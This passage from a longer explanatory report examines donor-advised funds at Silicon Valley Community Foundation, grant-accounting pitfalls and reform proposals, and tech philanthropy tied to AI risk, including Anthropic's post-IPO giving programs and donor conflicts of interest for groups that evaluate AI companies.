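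Even less is known about Nicholas and Jill Woodman's fund, because they did not name a cause when they set it up. It may have given away everything it received from the sale of the GoPro shares, or very little. If the fund still exists, it has probably made at least one grant every two years under SVCF's inactivity rule, but the size of those grants is unknown.

### Transfers between funds

Grant totals can mislead because a transfer from one DAF sponsor to another counts as a grant. For example, SVCF sent $25 million to Goldman Sachs in 2016 and $39 million to Fidelity's charitable fund in 2023. Both sums raised the grant totals on SVCF's tax returns without reaching a working charity.

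Much larger sums have come the other way. National Philanthropic Trust sent SVCF $925.6 million between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable. Each dollar counted as a grant from the Trust and then as a contribution to SVCF. If SVCF later sent it to a food bank, it would count as a grant again. National totals that simply add up sponsors' figures therefore overstate both what donors put into DAFs and what charities receive from them.

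Donors may have good reasons to move an account to another sponsor, such as lower fees or better advice, and the money remains charitable. SVCF deserves some credit for leaving these transfers out of its announced totals. But a donor could use a transfer to satisfy a rule on inactive funds, unless the sponsor doesn't count transfers as grants.

Private foundations can move their money into DAFs too. SVCF's guide for donors lists "transfer of a private foundation" among the assets SVCF accepts. A family that closes its foundation this way no longer has to follow the payout and disclosure rules for foundations, but it gives up legal control of the money.

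### Proposed reforms

Critics have proposed deadlines for grants, more disclosure and public pressure on sponsors. Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced the best-known federal bill, the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, in 2021, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would generally have allowed an immediate deduction only if the donor's advisory privileges ended within 15 years. The Treasury's 2023 proposed rules define DAFs and address improper grants, so finalizing them would not set a deadline. Collins and colleagues, who favor reform, call structural change "a pipe dream" under the current federal government.

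Sponsors reply that their donors already give quickly. National Philanthropic Trust stresses that the national payout rate has been at least 20% every year on record. Taylor thinks critics should worry about private foundations instead, and says she tells foundation leaders, "You all are sitting on your assets". She finds it strange that people are anxious about "a $25,000 DAF that gives out $5,000 grants every year".

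More than a third of SVCF's accounts hold $25,000 or less, but together they hold very little of its money. SVCF has more than 1,000 individual and family clients, about 60 corporate ones and over $10 billion, so the average client must have several million dollars there. A rule could exempt small accounts and still cover most of the assets.

How a payout rule is designed matters more than the percentage it sets. A 5% minimum for each sponsor would change almost nothing, because sponsors' average payout rates are already far higher. In the two-fund example, the active fund's grants would meet the requirement for both funds. A 5% minimum for each account would force the idle fund to grant $5 million, but with returns of 7% it would still grow. Only a deadline for granting the money would eventually empty the fund, and only if transfers to other DAFs didn't count as grants.

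A smaller change would be for sponsors to publish each account's balance and yearly grants under a number instead of the donor's name. This would answer Cantor's question about inactive funds and test Taylor's claim that the largest ones are the most active. It would not show who is funding a political group, and very large accounts would still be easy to recognize from their size.

In *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review in August 2026, Robert Foster proposes a public ranking of sponsors by the share of assets they grant. This reform would not need Congress. Sponsors that charge a percentage of assets earn more when money stays in the funds, and a ranking would give them a reason to encourage grants. Collins and colleagues already publish something close to such a ranking. They calculate that in 2025 DAFgiving360 held about $5.33 for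 every dollar it granted, while National Philanthropic Trust held $8.73.

A ranking would have the same weakness as the payout rate, since a few very active accounts could raise a sponsor's position while others sat idle. It would also need a strict definition of a grant, or a sponsor could rise in the ranking when a wealthy client moved an account to a competitor.

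## Later tech philanthropy and giving on AI risk

In December 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan announced that they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, over their lifetimes. They created the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic LLC, rather than giving the shares to SVCF, which already held their earlier gifts.

### What the couple gained from an LLC

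An LLC can buy a stake in a company, pay an individual, lobby for a law or spend money on a ballot measure. In 2016, for example, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative led an investment in Andela, a business that trained software developers in Africa. DAF rules forbid or restrict most of these activities.

Voting control was probably another reason Zuckerberg chose an LLC. When he gave shares to SVCF, he gave up the votes attached to them. The loss was small in 2013, but giving nearly all his stock to a sponsor would eventually have ended his control of Facebook. Through his own LLC, he could keep voting the shares.

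In return the couple gave up an immediate tax deduction, but they could not have used most of it. Under the 30% ceiling, they would have needed $150 billion of income over six years to deduct a single gift of $45 billion. With an LLC, they could give shares to charities in smaller amounts and claim a deduction each time.

They also kept their SVCF account, which very likely paid for the two Biohub grants about eight years after the couple founded the LLC.

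### Dustin Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy

Zuckerberg's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a private foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Open Philanthropy, which began as the organization that chose the foundation's grants, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI news site that discloses Coefficient Giving as its main funder. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

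Moskovitz has also had a fund at SVCF. It could have paid for some of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, but SVCF's tax returns can't show whether it did. Even if SVCF lists a grant to an AI safety group, the money could have come from another donor who cares about AI risk. Only a grant page or a recipient that named Moskovitz's fund could establish the link.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not say which nonprofit.

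### A public list of grants from an SVCF account

SVCF's best-documented link to AI risk is a donor-advised fund that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps there under its own name. SFF is essentially a website for collecting and evaluating applications from groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival, then recommending grants to donors. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that came indirectly from Tallinn.

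In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) invited applications, and a changing group of independent assessors reviewed them. The funders' priorities guided the assessors, who were free to support other work. They recommended general support for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI. SFF lists two amounts for the group, $112,000 and $239,000, and names Tallinn and Moskovitz as the funders. A charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, will receive the money on the group's behalf.

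If that grant goes through SVCF, the foundation's Form 990 will show only a payment to the institute, but SFF's list will still show who funded AI Impacts. An SVCF account therefore lets donors keep their giving private without requiring them to, and any other SVCF donor could publish a similar list.

SFF does not say which account pays each grant, though. It occasionally uses DAFs at other sponsors, and it pays some grants through a related organization, Survival and Flourishing Corp. An outsider can trace the AI Impacts grant from application to recommendation, but not to payment. Details can also change after the announcement. SFF has listed two receiving charities at different times for the same $203,000 award to AFFINE, a research network.

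Some recipients are not charities. The 2026 list includes $250,000 for Pronomos Capital Management, an LLC, to support education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions. A DAF could make such a grant only if the DAF's sponsor tracked how the company used the money, so this grant may well not have come from a DAF.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its main 2026 round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the high end of its original estimate. Even if all of that went through SVCF, it would equal only about 2% of the grants SVCF made in 2024, but it matters much more to small AI safety groups.

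The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, may be another link. It reportedly transferred $10 million to SVCF in 2025, but that figure needs checking against the institute's tax return. Even a confirmed transfer would not show how anyone had used the money, which could still be in a DAF.

### Anthropic's employee program and its other promises

The largest sums connected with AI are still mostly unspent. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market debuts of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and sold its first public shares in November at $83 each.

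Reports about the resulting "windfall" often add together four kinds of giving. The table values each at the offering price. The first two figures are scaled down from TechCrunch's estimates, made when the shares were at about $95. Canelakes (2026) reports those estimates and the terms in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| | Source of the shares | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
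| Employees' pledges | Staff | About $20 billion | Pledged through a company program; mostly locked up |
| Company match | Anthropic | About $46 billion | Depends on what employees pledge |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | About $70 billion | Shares already contributed; no timetable for spending |
| Founders' pledges | Seven co-founders | About $112 billion | Not legally binding |

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation program. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by newer staff. The older terms reportedly applied to as much as half of an employee's equity and the newer ones to a quarter. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock probably qualifies for the higher rate.

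This is a much stronger incentive than the tax rules offer. A 3-to-1 match would add $300 million to the founder's gift in the earlier example, while giving shares instead of selling them first added only $23.8 million. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the extra shares. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company recorded a non-cash expense for its giving in the figures it showed investors before the offering.

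Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock, according to Pollard. These shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but have no vote. They generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity can raise as much from them as from Class A shares.

Most of this stock can't be sold or given away yet. For most holders, including many employees, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner after Anthropic reports first-quarter results. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, but some of their shares become eligible for release at around 180 days.

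Employees can give through DAFs, which suit private stock because the donor can deduct its full market value. Daffy, an online company, is the only sponsor Pollard names as working with Anthropic, and Pollard does not mention SVCF. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier tech donors, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Federal law also sets no deadline for granting the money once the shares are in a DAF.

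The Public Benefit Fund belongs to the company and is separate from employees' pledges. Anthropic gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the offering price. With that baseline, the next addition would become possible at about $124.50 a share. The shares were close to that level by December 4, when Fortune reported them about 45% above the offering price.

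Like Zuckerberg and Chan, Anthropic set up its fund as an LLC. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this lets the fund switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The company has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts. It funds political work separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards.

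The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is the largest of the four and the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value has also risen quickly. Transformer put them at about $38 billion early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By late October they were worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

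Anthropic uses a community foundation for one commitment. In November 2026 it pledged $50 million to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation, separate from SVCF, for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local groups. This local giving is closer to the traditional purpose of a community foundation than most of the giving from SVCF's large accounts.

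### Should AI companies' staff fund the groups that assess them?

Several nonprofits test AI models for dangerous abilities or check companies' safety claims. Anthropic's employees know these groups, often agree with them and may soon have billions of dollars to give, which could create a conflict of interest for groups that review Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, led the February 2026 revision of the company's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. He has acknowledged the problem, and Transformer quotes him as writing that employees "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers.

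This funding can distort the field even if no donor asks for a favorable report. A group that hopes for a grant next year may soften its criticism this year. If the money will come from Anthropic stock, the group also has a reason to want the share price to stay high. Even if every group reports honestly, donors can fund the ones whose approach they like, so those groups grow while harsher critics stay small.

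METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It told Transformer, which is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, that it is usually much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center accepts neither corporate money from frontier AI developers nor personal gifts from their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

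Anonymous gifts through DAFs make such policies harder to enforce. A group that wants to refuse money from AI company employees would have to turn away anonymous grants or ask the sponsor to confirm that the donor isn't one. A published list like SFF's avoids the problem.

Other donors have a stake as investors. SFF's 2026 list includes $775,000 for METR from Tallinn and a further $1,426,000 marked separately. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The policy METR described to Transformer does not mention investors, though METR's tighter practice may cover some of them. A wealthy investor can have more at stake in a company's reputation than a junior employee does.

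Some critics think these interests already decide who gets funded. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. PauseAI wants to halt the development of advanced AI, so Anthropic's backers have an obvious reason to dislike it. But SFF's 2026 list includes both Tallinn ($1,017,000) and Moskovitz ($480,000) as funders of PauseAI Global, a related organization. This shows that two early Anthropic investors were willing to fund a group that opposes the company's main business, though it doesn't disprove Elmore's claim about Coefficient, which makes its own decisions.

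The main argument for accepting employees' money is that they understand the field, and few other donors can tell a useful safety experiment from a useless one. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if employees used their money to improve their own industry. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good, and it has many supporters at Anthropic.) Another argument is that the field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which has itself called for more funders to correct its blind spots.

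This is a good argument for letting employees fund AI safety research, but a much weaker one for letting them fund groups that assess the company they work for. An Anthropic engineer's expertise would be just as useful in choosing among university researchers who don't review Anthropic's safety claims. Employees could also give to a pooled fund and let independent assessors choose, though this helps only if the assessors don't all share the donors' outlook. If most of the new donors follow Coefficient's advice, the field will gain money without becoming more independent.

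Much of the money may go to causes other than AI risk. GiveWell's top charities, which provide malaria medicine, bed nets and vaccines, are popular with effective altruists, and giving to them creates no conflict with the donor's job. Pollard reports that in July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work.

### How much later donors owe to SVCF

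The best evidence that donors copied one another at SVCF comes from 2014. Within two years of the first Facebook gift, Nicholas Woodman and both founders of WhatsApp had given SVCF large blocks of stock. Tax law explains why they gave shares soon after a windfall, but not why they all chose SVCF when Fidelity and Schwab offered the same deduction for lower fees. The WhatsApp founders had just sold their company to Facebook, so they could easily have heard about SVCF from Zuckerberg. But SVCF was also nearby and was courting technology companies, and none of these donors has publicly credited Zuckerberg's example.

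Zuckerberg and Moskovitz may also have influenced when other founders give. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the two had "signaled a shift in norms around tech wealth" by starting in mid-career rather than after retirement. SVCF can claim only part of the credit, because Moskovitz and Tuna started with a private foundation, a year before Zuckerberg's first large gift to SVCF.

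The use of DAFs in general can be explained without SVCF. Fidelity opened its charitable arm in 1991, 16 years before SVCF existed, and SVCF's total assets in 2024 equaled less than 4% of the money in DAFs nationwide. An Anthropic employee with private shares, a large tax bill and no time to run a foundation would have good reason to open a DAF even if SVCF had never existed.

Anthropic's other choices don't follow SVCF's model either. The Facebook gifts included nothing like Anthropic's 3-to-1 match. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is an LLC, as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was, but that may be a coincidence, since any company that wanted to make grants and also pay people directly would have reason to consider an LLC.

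A comparison with founders elsewhere would be a better test. If founders in Seattle or New York put similar shares of their fortunes into DAFs after their companies went public, the tax rules are probably enough to explain the pattern. If founders near SVCF gave more, or gave earlier, after allowing for wealth, SVCF's recruiting and the example of its first large donors probably made a difference.
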